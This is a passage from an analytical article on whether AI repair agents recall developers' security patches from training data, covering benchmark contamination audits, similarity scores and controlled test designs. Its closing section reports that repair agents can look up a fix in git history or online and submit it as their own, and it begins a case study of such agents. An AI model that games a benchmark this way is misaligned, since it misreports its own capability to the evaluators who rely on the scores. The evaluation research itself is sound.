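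The prompt also affects how likely a model is to match the developer's patch without recalling it. *DDBench* (2026), a collection of bugs in distributed systems, excludes any bug whose public issue thread names the faulty function or describes how to fix it, because an agent could derive the patch from the thread alone. A match on such a bug would be weak evidence of recall even if the patch were unusual.

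### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a match should change an evaluator's mind. It needs three numbers: the probability of recall before anyone compares the patches (the prior), the chance of a match if the model recalled the patch, and the chance of a match if it did not. With R for recall and M for a match:

P(R | M) = P(M | R) × P(R) / [P(M | R) × P(R) + P(M | not R) × P(not R)]

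Suppose the prior probability that a model recalls the developer's patch is 0.3, and a model that recalls the patch has a 0.9 chance of reproducing it. A model that does not recall the patch has a 0.5 chance of writing the same one if it is a one-line guard, but only a 0.001 chance if it is distinctive. These figures are invented.

| | One-line guard | Distinctive patch |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with recall, per 1,000 repairs | 270 | 270 |
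| Matches without recall, per 1,000 repairs | 350 | 0.7 |
| Probability of recall, given a match | 0.44 | 0.997 |

Most models that produce the matching guard do so without recalling the fix, and a match raises the evaluator's estimated probability of recall only from 0.3 to 0.44. A match on the distinctive patch makes recall nearly certain.

The prior also matters far more for the guard. An evaluator who starts at 0.05 moves only to 0.09 after seeing the guard match, and one who starts at 0.7 moves only to 0.81. With the distinctive patch, even the evaluator who starts at 0.05 reaches 0.98.

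Guards make up more than half of the C and C++ security fixes that Liu and colleagues analysed. Some contain unusual limits or sit in unexpected places, but many do not. Any competent model will therefore match a good number of the developers' patches in a benchmark built from such fixes.

### Details that carry evidence

The chance of a match without recall falls when a patch contains details that neither the flaw nor the surrounding code would lead a programmer to. Several kinds are useful:

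- An odd constant, such as a limit of 4,093 in a program where everything else points to 4,096.
- An edit that has nothing to do with the flaw. Developers often tidy up other code in the same commit, and *PatchBench* found that many security commits contain unrelated changes.
- The wording of a comment or error message, or the name of a new helper function.
- A mistake in the developer patch that the model repeats.

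*PatchBench* describes a commit to the graphics library Skia that a public vulnerability dataset lists as the fix for a memory overflow. The commit only deletes a macro, which changes the width of a data type. As a result, the program reads the proof of concept differently and no longer crashes, but the overflow remains. If a model deleted the same macro to fix the overflow, that choice would be hard to explain without recall.

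Several details that are weak evidence of recall on their own can be strong evidence together. If a model would choose a particular return code one time in 20 and a particular comment one time in 50, the chance of both is one in 1,000, assuming the choices are independent. The tester also has to check that the details are not available in the repository, since an error message that looks distinctive may already appear in another function in the same file.

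### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's search for such details in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from resolved issues in twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, had hidden tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter may have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, so the model could have learned the name without seeing the patch. That would be contamination but not recall of the patch.

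The company then automated the search. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, developer patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw task-specific details out of three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge model rated the answers. For answers rated as showing strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the published examples.

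Each model has one published example, and the examples differ in how much they prove. GPT-5.2 received a task identifier and part of the description, which said that Django's login code should not query the database when the username is missing. It answered with the developer's condition, `if username is None or password is None`, followed by an early return. OpenAI calls this the exact developer patch, but the condition is a standard guard, and the description already contained the username check. The model also put the condition before the code that looks for the username under another name, while the developers put it after. As a result, the model's version would reject logins on sites that use, for example, an email address as the username.

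Claude Opus 4.5 received an identifier and a short description of a change to stop the astronomy library Astropy from converting certain arrays automatically. It correctly named the file and method, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. The developer patch deleted these lines, so the model could have learned them from any copy of the file that predates the patch. The quotation is convincing evidence that the model memorized part of Astropy, but weaker evidence that it memorized the patch.

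Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier. It described the flaw, which let usernames end in a line break, and produced the patch with the correct file and line numbers. The patch replaces `$` with `\Z` in two search patterns, because `$` also matches just before a final line break. This fix is among the most routine, and a model given the code and a description of the flaw could easily work it out, so a match in that case would show little. Because Gemini had neither, this example is the best evidence of recall among the three.

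Withholding the code and the description can therefore make even a standard fix informative. But such a probe tests whether a model can reproduce a patch on request, not whether it recalled the patch while repairing the program. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark of successive change requests to Python projects, measured both. When given the first 40% of a passage from a developer's change, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 27 passages exactly. When it worked on the same requests as an agent, its solutions contained on average only 20% of the lines in those passages. The ten models tested also succeeded about equally often on the requests where their code was most and least similar to the developers'. These were ordinary programming requests, and recalled text might appear more often in security fixes because they leave less room for variation.

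Hidden tests can also raise the share of matches among passing patches, because some tests enforce particular implementation details. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently and found that 35.5% had such tests. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions, so only patches that use that name can pass. Matches on this name are still evidence of recall, since it is hard to guess.

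When OpenAI ran the same search on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete developer patch. This suggests that the search does not produce strong matches on every benchmark. But the comparison is uneven, because longer patches are much harder to reproduce in full. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the median developer patch changes 7 lines in SWE-bench Verified and 94 in SWE-bench Pro.

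### DiffBLEU and PatchBench's memorization study

*PatchBench* includes the most direct study of matching in security repair. It aims to count patches that are nearly the same as the developer's even when the text differs. It starts from an example in OpenEXR, an image library. The agent Codex added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value, but it worded the error message differently, added a comment and changed a loop limit that the developers had left alone.

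To recognize such cases, the team designed a similarity score called DiffBLEU. It compares the developer's changed lines, Δ*r*, with the agent's, Δ*c*, and also compares the relevant code around the changes, *C*r and *C*c:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(Δ*r*, Δ*c*) + 0.3 × BLEU*w*(Δ*r*, Δ*c*) + 0.2 × Match*ast*(*C*r, *C*c) + 0.2 × Match*df*(*C*r, *C*c)

BLEU measures shared runs of tokens, and BLEU*w* does the same with extra weight on the programming language's keywords. Match*ast* is the share of matching pieces of program structure, such as conditions and loops. Match*df* is the share of matching links between where the program sets a value and where it uses it. The score treats added and deleted lines as different vocabularies, so adding a check never counts as a match for removing one.

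The team classifies a patch as memorized if it scores above 0.75. Structure contributes up to 0.4 to the score, so a patch whose structure matches perfectly needs to average only about 0.58 on the two text measures. The structural comparison also covers some of the code around the change, which will often be similar because both patches start from the same program.

DiffBLEU removes comments and replaces literal values with placeholders before comparing patches. This makes sense for finding patches with the same logic, but comments, error messages and odd constants are among the best evidence of recall. A patch with the developer's odd limit can receive the same score as one with an obvious limit.

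The study used SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerability repair tasks in C and C++ programs. In one condition, a model received the code that the developer's patch changes, along with the enclosing function and related definitions, and wrote a patch without running anything. In the other, a repair agent built on the same model had the whole repository, the proof of concept, and commands to build and test the program.

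| Model and agent | Model alone, above 0.75 | Repair agent, above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

According to the appendix on validation, the team set the threshold by first having another model, Kimi K2.6, write patches for 100 vulnerabilities. Three security researchers judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the developer's in control flow, use of variables and error handling. The team chose a threshold that agreed with the majority, then tested it on 100 further vulnerabilities. The researchers considered every patch above the threshold similar, along with 1.1% of those below it.

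With 100 patches, a rate of 1.1% means one miss among roughly ninety patches below the threshold, so the finding of no false alarms rests on only about ten patches. More importantly, the researchers judged how similar the patches were, but nobody established whether Kimi K2.6 had recalled anything, so the validation supports the argument's first premise without testing the second.

The study also reports no comparison with flaws fixed after the models' training cutoffs, the dates after which nothing entered their training data. On *PatchBench*'s own altered tasks, the share above the threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4%, but the fixes in those tasks are also harder to locate, so the tasks are not matched controls. The study's stated purpose is to raise awareness that models can train on old patches and produce very similar ones, not to identify memorized training data.

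### Why repair agents match more often

The paper suggests that agents give the model better code context, which helps it produce memorized content. This is plausible, since an agent that reads through a repository gives the model a much longer prompt of the kind that extraction tests use. File paths and neighbouring functions could help a model recognize the project. But the models working alone already had the function that the developers changed, so the extra prompting would have to come from code further away.

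Alternatively, the patch may match because the context reveals the natural fix. An agent can search the repository for the details that a fix pattern leaves open, such as the size of a buffer, the error code that the project's other functions return and how they report errors. Because the developers followed the same conventions, an agent that fills in every detail correctly will often write something close to their patch, even if it has never seen it.

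Agents probably also write more working patches than models alone, which could by itself raise the average similarity. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the proof of concept in 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks. Suppose a quarter of working patches resemble the developer's, with or without an agent. If models alone wrote a working patch 44% of the time and agents 98% of the time, 11% of the models' patches and about 25% of the agents' would be above the similarity threshold. These shares match the study's, and recall would play no part in the difference.

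The OpenEXR patch could reflect either recall of the developers' fix or use of a common fix pattern. A boundary check before the dangerous access is the usual remedy, and the surrounding code may determine where the check goes and what it returns. The comment and the wording of the error message, which would be hardest to arrive at independently, differ from the developers' versions. The agent also made a change that the developers did not. Recall is still possible, because a model can remember the logic of a patch and reword everything else.

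The 25% figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of recalled near-copies in this experiment. The true share could be close to 25% or close to zero, and the rise from 11% doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### How matched controls would settle it

Flaws fixed after the model's training cutoff can help distinguish the two explanations. If context triggers memory, it should make an agent's patches more similar to the developer's by much less on these flaws than on older ones, because there is no patch to remember. If context reveals the natural fix, the gain should be about the same for both.

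Suppose that a tester repeats the study with 300 newer flaws. The first column below holds the real averages, and the other two hold invented results:

| | Older flaws | Newer flaws, result A | Newer flaws, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| Repair agents | 25% | 23% | 7% |
| Gain from the agent | 14 points | 13 points | 2 points |

Result A would support the rival explanation, because agents would match unseen patches almost as often as old ones, and recall could account for only about 2 of the 25 percentage points. Under Result B, around 18 of the 25 points would disappear when agents had nothing to recall. That would support recall as the explanation, since exposure would account for roughly seven in ten of the similar patches on older flaws.

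The test may miss a small effect. With 300 flaws in each group and each agent's patches analyzed separately, the margin of error for the difference between 25% and 23% is about seven points either way. Result A would therefore be compatible with no recall or with recall in several percent of cases. To judge a single patch, the tester could rank its score among the controls' scores, as in the conformal test.

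The newer flaws have to resemble the older ones in everything that affects the chance of a match. They should come from the same projects and weakness classes, need patches of similar length, and have crash reports that reveal as much. Their fixes must also be new. Cooper and colleagues had to remove quotations of older material from the recent books they used as controls. Copied security fixes need to be removed too, because a project's "new" patch may be a copy of one that a related program published years earlier.

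Researchers have tried weaker versions of this comparison on ordinary bugs. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from 2024 and 2025 only an issue description and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. The models named the right file for 60–76% of issues in SWE-bench Verified, 50–68% of more recent issues from the same projects, and at most 53% of issues from seven other popular projects. When the models had to rewrite functions that the researchers had deleted, up to 35% of their five-token sequences matched the developers' code on SWE-bench tasks, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

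The recent issues are the most useful control here because they come from the same projects. The gap is much smaller with them than with the other projects, so part of the larger gap may come from knowing the twelve projects well rather than from having seen the particular tasks. The two sets of issues may also differ in how clearly they describe the problem. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) adapts both probes to use controls from the same repository. It also checks the scoring method for false positives before interpreting any difference, since superficial similarity can raise an overlap score.

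*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* made a similar comparison with more recent models. Each model received the first 40% of a passage from a developer's change and tried to complete it. The controls were other passages from the same repositories, dated before the model's cutoff. A completion counted as a match if it was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Benchmark passages | Other passages, same repositories | Difference within repositories (95% interval) |
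|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.2% | 13.8% | +4.0 points (−1.7 to +10.2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 8.7% | +2.6 points (−3.9 to +9.4) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.1% | 14.5% | +0.6 points (−8.5 to +9.7) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.7% | −0.1 points (−2.1 to +1.7) |

There is no clear sign that Claude Opus 5.5 reproduces benchmark passages more often than the controls, which are other code from the same projects. Its 19.2% rate therefore doesn't by itself show that it memorized the benchmark. But the models may have trained on the controls too, so equal rates can mean that a model memorized both groups or neither.

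If the passages were easy to predict from their first 40%, GPT-6 Astra should also have completed many of them, but it completed fewer than 2%. This suggests that the three Claude models have memorized parts of these repositories in general, as *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* also concludes. The comparison is not conclusive, because models may differ in how readily they copy source code on request. Claude Opus 5, for instance, refused about a third of the time.

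## Tests designed to make a recalled fix fail

Comparing patches reveals little when the fix is short and standard. A tester can instead change the task so that remembering the developer patch no longer helps. A model that relies on recall should then fail more often, while one that applies a fix pattern should do about as well as before, since it fits the pattern to the code it receives. This reasoning holds only if the change leaves the repair equally difficult, and most of the changes researchers have tried probably made it harder.

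### Marking the wrong line

Many repair tests show the model a vulnerable function with the faulty line marked. Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, plan to mark the wrong line instead. They suspect that much of the reported success comes from published fixes in the training data, combined with prompts that show exactly where the fix belongs. Some prompts delete the faulty lines and have the model fill the gap, so it only has to complete text it may have memorized.

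One planned study will use Vul4J and VJBench, two collections of real Java vulnerabilities with tests that trigger each one. The researchers will add the comment `// BUG` two, four or eight lines above or below the true position, giving up to six misleading versions of each prompt. They expect that a model relying on recall will recognize the function and write the stored fix wherever the comment is, and that a model working from the marked line is unlikely to write the right fix when the line is wrong.

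The plan predicts that certain scores will be the same, which calls for an unusual statistical test. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, because the experiment may simply be too small. Camporese and Massacci therefore borrow a method for showing that a generic drug works like the original. The tester chooses a margin δ in advance and has to reject two claims about the true difference *d*: that *d* ≤ −δ, and that *d* ≥ δ. If recall explains the models' success, three pairs of conditions should give equivalent scores:

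- naming the type of flaw, or saying only that there is one
- marking the faulty line, or giving only the function
- placing the mark two lines away, or four to eight lines away

The paper is a registered report, a plan that researchers publish before they collect their data. No results appear to be public yet.

Equal scores at different distances would not distinguish recall from pattern use. A model that applies fix patterns can read the whole function and ignore a mark on a line that obviously isn't at fault, so its score might not depend on the distance either. Comparing scores with the wrong mark and the correct mark would be more useful, because a model that only recalls should score the same with both.

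Camporese and Massacci illustrate their suspicion of memorization with `toFloatArray`, a nine-line Java function that turns a list of objects into an array of numbers. Line 6 treats each object as a number without checking that it is one. They gave GPT-3.5 the function with the flaw marked four lines too high, on an opening brace, and the model still wrote the developers' fix. They ask how likely this would be if the model had not memorized the fix.

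It seems quite likely to me that GPT-3.5 could have produced this fix without recalling it. A brace can't be vulnerable, so the flaw must be elsewhere, and the unchecked conversion is the only risky operation in the function. The usual remedy is a type check, which leaves open only how to handle an object that isn't a number. If the developers had handled that case in an unusual way and GPT-3.5 had done the same, the example would be much better evidence of recall.

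GPT-3.5 failed when the mark was two lines too low, on `return retval;`. It reported that the function was exposing an internal array that other code could modify. This is a common warning in Java, but it doesn't apply here because the function has just created the array. If the model had simply recognized `toFloatArray` and reproduced its fix, the misplaced mark should not have mattered. It seems instead to have applied a fix pattern that suited the marked line. The plan allows for poor performance when the mark is below the flaw, which makes its predictions about recall harder to refute.

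The plan also rests on the broader premise that a model can write a correct patch from the function alone only if it has seen a very similar human patch. `toFloatArray` is a counterexample, because the missing check is evident from the code. So is the web shop's query, which has a flaw covered in any tutorial on SQL injection. The premise is more plausible for the mail server, where the function that frees the session record may not refer to the timer at all. A correct patch from the function alone is therefore good evidence of recall only if the function lacks information that the fix requires.

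*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a wrong mark on a different benchmark, made up of CVEs in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. On average, the models repaired 54.3 vulnerabilities with the right line marked, 46.3 with no line marked and 42.7 with a wrong line marked. These numbers should have been about equal if the models had relied only on recall. Moving the mark from the right line to a wrong one reduced repairs by about a fifth, so the models were using the location. The repairs they still made with a wrong line marked could be recalled fixes or fixes for flaws as visible as the one in `toFloatArray`.

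### Altering the code

A tester can also change the program itself. If a model has memorized a patch together with the code around it, changing that code should make the model less likely to recall the patch, and the memorized lines may no longer fit. A model that applies a fix pattern should still be able to fix the flaw, as long as it is as easy to see as before.

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen models, from GPT-3.5 to a small version of DeepSeek-R1, on 15 authentic flaws from Vul4J and 41 artificial variants. Each model had one attempt per flaw and received only the vulnerable function and a request to fix it. Eight of the authentic flaws (53%) were repaired by at least one model, compared with 10 of the variants (24%). The paper attributes the gap to the models' difficulty generalizing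 beyond familiar vulnerabilities.

However, the variants change the flaw itself rather than the code around it. An earlier project created them by using another model, CodeBERT, to change small parts of the repaired function. About 4% of the candidates failed the tests in the same way as the original flaw. In one real case, an attacker could reach restricted folders by putting `.` or `..` into a web address. The developer's patch builds the new address and checks it for these sequences. The variant keeps the check but applies it to the parameter's name, which makes it useless.

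This changes the task from adding a missing check, which is the fix pattern, to noticing that an existing check tests the wrong variable. A model that is good at applying fix patterns could easily fail on the variant because the function looks already fixed. Recall might even help more with the variant than with the original, because later releases of the project contain the repaired function and the model would only have to restore one word. The lower score on the variants is therefore weak evidence that the models recalled the authentic fixes.

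The choice of flaws also widens the gap. Three of the 15 account for 23 of the 41 variants, and no model appears to have repaired these three in their authentic form either. The fix for one of them, in the graphics library Batik, includes an upgrade in a build file that the models never received. Without these three flaws, the repair rates would be 8 of 12 (67%) for authentic flaws and 10 of 18 (56%) for variants, a difference too small to mean much with so few cases.

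For a flaw in the security library ESAPI, all fourteen models wrote the developers' exact two lines, which switch the encryption to AES-GCM, a mode that detects tampering, and require a 128-bit authentication tag. Such different models may have agreed only because the fix is very widely documented, not because they recalled the patch. The fix is the standard advice for such a flaw, and some of the models had only seven billion parameters and so relatively little room to memorize individual patches.

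De Koning and colleagues avoid changing the task in this way because their edits preserve the program's behaviour. They replaced function and variable names with synonyms, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, reversed conditions and made similar small edits. They used ordinary Java bugs and prompted seven models ten times for each version of each bug. Each prompt contained the faulty function, a failing test and its error trace. On Defects4J, the older collection, every model's success rate fell, by amounts ranging from about 4 percentage points for GPT-4o to 16 for Llama 3.1.

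Altered code could still be harder to repair even if it behaves identically. To allow for that, a tester can make the same alterations to bugs that the model hasn't seen, and subtract:

drop due to recall = (old bugs, original − old bugs, altered) − (new bugs, original − new bugs, altered)

De Koning and colleagues also altered bugs from GitBug-Java, the newer collection, and tested three models on them. Their results allow this calculation:

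| Model | Change on older bugs | Change on newer bugs | Extra drop on older bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.9 points | +0.3 points | 5.2 points |
| GPT-4o | −4.0 points | +1.8 points | 5.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | −5.8 points | −8.7 points | −2.9 points |

Recall could explain the extra drop for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o mini shows the opposite pattern. The figures for newer bugs are also very uncertain, because they cover only 37, 17 and 15 bugs respectively. These bugs may not have been new to the models either, because the paper lists the three training cutoffs as October and November 2023, and developers had published nearly all the fixes by then.

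The averages have another problem, mainly for the weaker models. They include only bugs that the model fixed at least once in their original form, so some of the drop would appear even if the alterations had no effect. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing each bug on any attempt. In ten attempts, it has a 40% chance of fixing a given bug at least once, and the bugs it does fix will have an average success rate of about 12.5%. When the model tries those bugs again, the average will fall back to about 5%. This effect could account for most of the fall in StarCoder2's average from 13.9% to 6.1%. It matters much less for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 77% on the original versions. The team could have removed the effect by choosing the bugs with one set of attempts and measuring success with another.

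The paper's case for recall also rests on a link between the drop and negative log-likelihood, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. For the four open models, the average drop was larger among the fifth of bugs whose original files were most predictable than among those in the middle, as we would expect from recall. Within the more predictable half of the bugs, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.40, and one of the four was not statistically significant.

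But a file can be predictable because its code is plain, and bugs in plain code may be easier to fix. Success rates on easy bugs also have further to fall, and the drops were largest for bugs that the models had fixed most reliably. In three of the four models, the drop grew again for the least predictable files, where recall is least likely. De Koning and colleagues suggest that the models had low confidence on this code, so any change could disrupt their output. They also measured how well the models predicted the original buggy file, which does not establish that the models remembered the fix.

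Comparing the kinds of alteration also doesn't show whether the models recalled the fixes. Turning a chain of `else if` statements into nested ones was the most consistently harmful change for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, while renaming on its own rarely mattered, except for Gemma 2. Nesting makes a function harder to follow, which explains its effect at least as well as recall does. Results on some individual bugs are more suggestive of recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed one bug in the Jsoup library in all ten attempts before the alterations and in none after them. Slightly less readable code would not normally make such an easy repair fail every time, although this was the worst case among 409 bugs.

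Altering code doesn't reliably prevent recall. Kong and colleagues found that models kept producing the original fixes for heavily altered bugs.

### Moving an old flaw into newer code

*PatchBench* combines alteration with a change of setting. Its authors take a historical flaw in a C or C++ program and put it into a much later version of the same program, as follows:

1. They reverse the developer patch, which produces an edit that brings the flaw back.
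2. They search the project's history for the newest version in which this edit works. The program must compile, the original proof of concept must cause the same error, and the developer patch must still remove it.
3. They rewrite the code around the patch site. They rename variables, reorganize loops, swap operands and insert distracting code. They also make a less predictable change, such as moving a condition into a new function.
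4. They write a reference patch by hand for the altered program, leaving out any changes in the developer patch that had nothing to do with the flaw.

After the third step, the developer patch no longer applies, so a correct patch can't be a verbatim copy of it. Copied lines may refer to variables that no longer exist, or the function they belong in may now have a different structure. The agents also had no web access, so they could not look up the fix.

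These tests leave fix patterns fully usable, as they should, because a missing bounds check needs the same kind of fix in a newer version of the program. But a model can also use a remembered diagnosis, meaning what it learned about the cause of the particular flaw from the bug report, the commit or an advisory.

Remembering the cause of a flaw can save much of the work of fixing it. One flaw in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language, causes a crash in the component that runs compiled code, but the root cause is in the compiler. When a call has many arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array, and for one kind of call it used a limit of 14 where it needed 13. Someone who remembers this can go straight to the compiler and look for the comparison, even if its variables have been renamed. They would still have to write a patch, but changing a limit is easy compared with tracing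 the crash back to the compiler.

The design of *PatchBench* makes this sort of memory particularly valuable. It includes only flaws whose fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. To check that the two places are far enough apart, the team compares the functions active when the program first reaches the patch site (*F*p) with those active at the crash (*F*c), and requires

|*F*p ∩ *F*c| / |*F*p ∪ *F*c| ≤ 1/2

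The agents receive the project's name and the crash report. Because the team rewrites only the code around the patch site, the report may still look much like the one for the original flaw. A model trained on the old report could recognize it.

Some evidence suggests that agents don't often use such memories. In 92 tasks from SEC-bench, the older benchmark with unaltered programs, the developers patched code outside the functions in the crash report. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still edited functions from the crash report in 64% of these tasks. If the model remembered where the developers made their fix, it usually didn't limit its edits to that location. In the other 36%, it may have traced the cause or remembered it.

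Near-copies of the reference fix almost disappeared on *PatchBench*. This was partly inevitable because the team appears to have scored the patches against its new reference patches, so even the old fix, with its old variable names, would have scored lower. About 40% of the agents' patches scored zero because they changed entirely different parts of the program, probably more because the flaws are hard to locate than because of the transplant.

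Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original proof of concept in 97.2% of the *PatchBench* tasks, almost exactly the same rate as on SEC-bench. The agent evidently didn't need near-copies of the developer patch to stop a crash. But a surface-level guard can often stop a crash, so this comparison doesn't establish whether the agent would repair root causes equally well without recall.

A better comparison would use the same 213 flaws in three forms: in the original program, in the newer version without further changes, and in the newer version with the patch site rewritten. The agents would face the same tests each time. If the success rate fell only in the third form, the rewriting would have caused the drop. The tester could then make similar changes to recent flaws to measure how much of the drop came from added difficulty.

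### New flaws and private code

A tester can leave the program unchanged by using flaws that were fixed after the model's training cutoff. A model that relies on recall should do worse on these flaws than on older ones, because the developers' patches were not in its training data. A model that applies fix patterns should do equally well on both groups if they are equally hard.

The tester needs the date when the fix, or any copy of it, first became public, and it is easy to get this wrong. Camporese and Massacci give the example of PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerable functions and their fixes. PrimeVul appeared at a conference in May 2025, a year after the release of GPT-4o mini, but its data had been on GitHub since March 2024, and developers had published the fixes earlier still. A tester who relied on the conference date could wrongly rule out that the model had seen the fixes in training.

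The cause of a vulnerability can become public before the fix does. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found vulnerabilities take a median of 270 days to fix. If a flaw is described publicly before the training cutoff and repaired afterwards, the training data may contain an explanation of the cause but not the patch. A tester can exclude both by choosing flaws that nobody had discussed publicly before the cutoff.

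The new flaws also have to match the old ones in difficulty, which can depend on how many separate places a fix must change. Ye and colleagues built LoopRepair, a system that predicts which lines need changing before it writes a patch, because these are often not the lines where the flaw appears. In one Linux driver, for instance, the vulnerable line creates a small buffer in the wrong kind of memory. The fix has to replace that line, handle a failed allocation and release the new buffer at the end. In two large collections of C and C++ flaws, 60% and 54% needed edits in several separate places. If a group of newer flaws contained a larger share of these, scores would fall even for a model that recalled nothing.

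LoopRepair wrote patches that stopped the proof of concept for 27 of 40 flaws in its main test. The paper's worked example is a vulnerability from 2016, so recent models could have learned about it from years of training data. Results on flaws that old can't show how much a system depends on recall. *PATCHEVAL* would be convenient for comparing flaws from before and after a model's training cutoff, because it covers CVEs reported from 2015 to 2025. A tester could divide them at each model's cutoff, and both groups would have been selected and prepared by the same team in the same way.

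Weak grading can hide the effect of recall in such a comparison. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* warns that a patch may block the malicious text in the proof of concept while other inputs can still reach the vulnerable code. If a model recalls proper repairs for old flaws but writes only surface-level guards for new ones, it could score equally well on both when the tester runs only the original proof of concept.

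Testing on private code keeps the whole project out of the training data, as well as the patch. In a study presented at the ASE 2025 software engineering conference, models' F1 scores for detecting vulnerabilities were about 20 points lower on private code. F1 falls both when a model misses flaws and when it raises false alarms. A gap this large is a good reason to distrust scores from public projects alone.

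This is only indirect evidence about recalled patches. The task was to classify code as vulnerable or not, and a model could have memorized that a public function was vulnerable without memorizing its fix. Private programs also use internal libraries and conventions that are unfamiliar to a model, which would make detection harder even for a model that had memorized no public answers. The same unfamiliarity would make it harder to fill the slots in a fix pattern, so a lower repair score on private code could mean that the model has learned the pattern but can't work out what the company's own functions do.

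### Searching the training data and asking for the patch

Some checks keep the repair task unchanged and test whether the training data contains the fix or the model has memorized it. When the training data is available, a tester can search it for the test cases. If recall contributes to the model's repairs, the model should fix a higher share of the flaws it was trained on than of comparable flaws it was not.

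Li and colleagues found that 13 of the 435 samples used to test VulKey, their system for repairing flaws with stored patterns, overlapped with the training data. VulKey had repaired 2 of the 13. At its overall rate of 31.5%, it would have repaired about 4. Leaving out all 13 would raise its score to about 32%, so the overlap didn't inflate the result. But 13 samples are too few to show whether exposure helps in general, and the overlapping flaws may also have been unusually hard.

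A search of the training data can find exact copies of a fix and, with more effort, copies with renamed identifiers, but it would miss an advisory that describes the fix in ordinary language. Finding no match is therefore good evidence that the model didn't recall the fix verbatim, but weaker evidence that it didn't recall the logic. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models because the companies don't publish it.

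Anyone can test for recall by asking a model for a patch without showing it the code. Nong, Yang and colleagues (2025), who built the patching system *APPATCH*, did this by giving models a CVE number. If a model supplies the correct file, function and changed lines, it must have learned them in training, because the prompt contained no code to work from. In OpenAI's audit, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django patch in this way from a task identifier.

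A wrong answer or a refusal means much less, because the CVE number is only one possible cue for recall, and often a poor one. Developers may publish a fix without mentioning a CVE number, and some security flaws never get one, including two of the 15 that Garg and colleagues used. A model might fail to connect a number to its flaw and still complete the patch when given the surrounding code. A tester who wants to exclude recall should therefore also try the project's name, the crash report and the code just before the change.

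A correct answer is also limited evidence of recall. If the fix is common, the model may know the type of flaw from the CVE entry and guess the rest, so the answer needs details the model couldn't have guessed. Even then, as with OpenAI's probes, the model might have worked out the fix while repairing the program instead of recalling it.

### What each design can rule out

Changing the task can make it harder, so a failed repair doesn't establish that the model had relied on recall. A successful repair is easier to interpret, because the model can't have produced it by repeating a fix that the test was designed to make fail.

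| Test and result | What it rules out | What could still explain a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| The model repairs the flaw although the mark is on the wrong line | Dependence on the exact location | Recall, or a fix pattern for a flaw that is visible in the function |
| The model repairs code with new names and structure | Copying a patch whose lines no longer fit | Recall adapted to the new code, or a fix pattern |
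| The model repairs an old flaw in a newer version with a rewritten patch site | Verbatim use of the developer patch | A remembered diagnosis, recalled logic or a fix pattern |
| The model repairs a flaw fixed after the cutoff | Recall of that patch, if no earlier copy was public | A fix pattern, or an explanation published before the fix |
| The model repairs private code | Recall of the patch and the project, if neither has leaked | A fix pattern, or a public patch for open-source code that the company copied |
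| A search of all the training data finds no copy of the patch | Verbatim recall | Recall from a reworded description, or a fix pattern |
| The model can't produce the patch from its CVE number | Retrieval with that number as the only reminder | Recall prompted by the code or crash report, or a fix pattern |

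## Looking up a fix and carrying it to other code

If maintainers fixed a flaw after a model's training cutoff, the model can't recall their patch, but a repair agent may still be able to look it up. An agent with web access can usually find the patch in the project's public repository, and an agent with only a local copy of the program may find it in the git history, the record of changes that often comes with the code. For the mail server, the agent could then submit the maintainers' forty lines, including the flag and helper function, as if the model had recalled them.

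When an agent recalls a fix, it draws on the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. When it looks one up, it adds the text of the fix to its prompt as it works. Lookups are easier to detect because the agent's log lists the pages it opened and the commands it ran, while recall leaves no such record. But a logged lookup doesn't rule out recall, since the model may also have trained on the patch, and the agent may have known what to search for because it half remembered the fix.

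### Three agents that found the answer

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) of Northwestern University collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. In three case studies, they left a way to find the answer available and recorded what the coding agent Claude Code did. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

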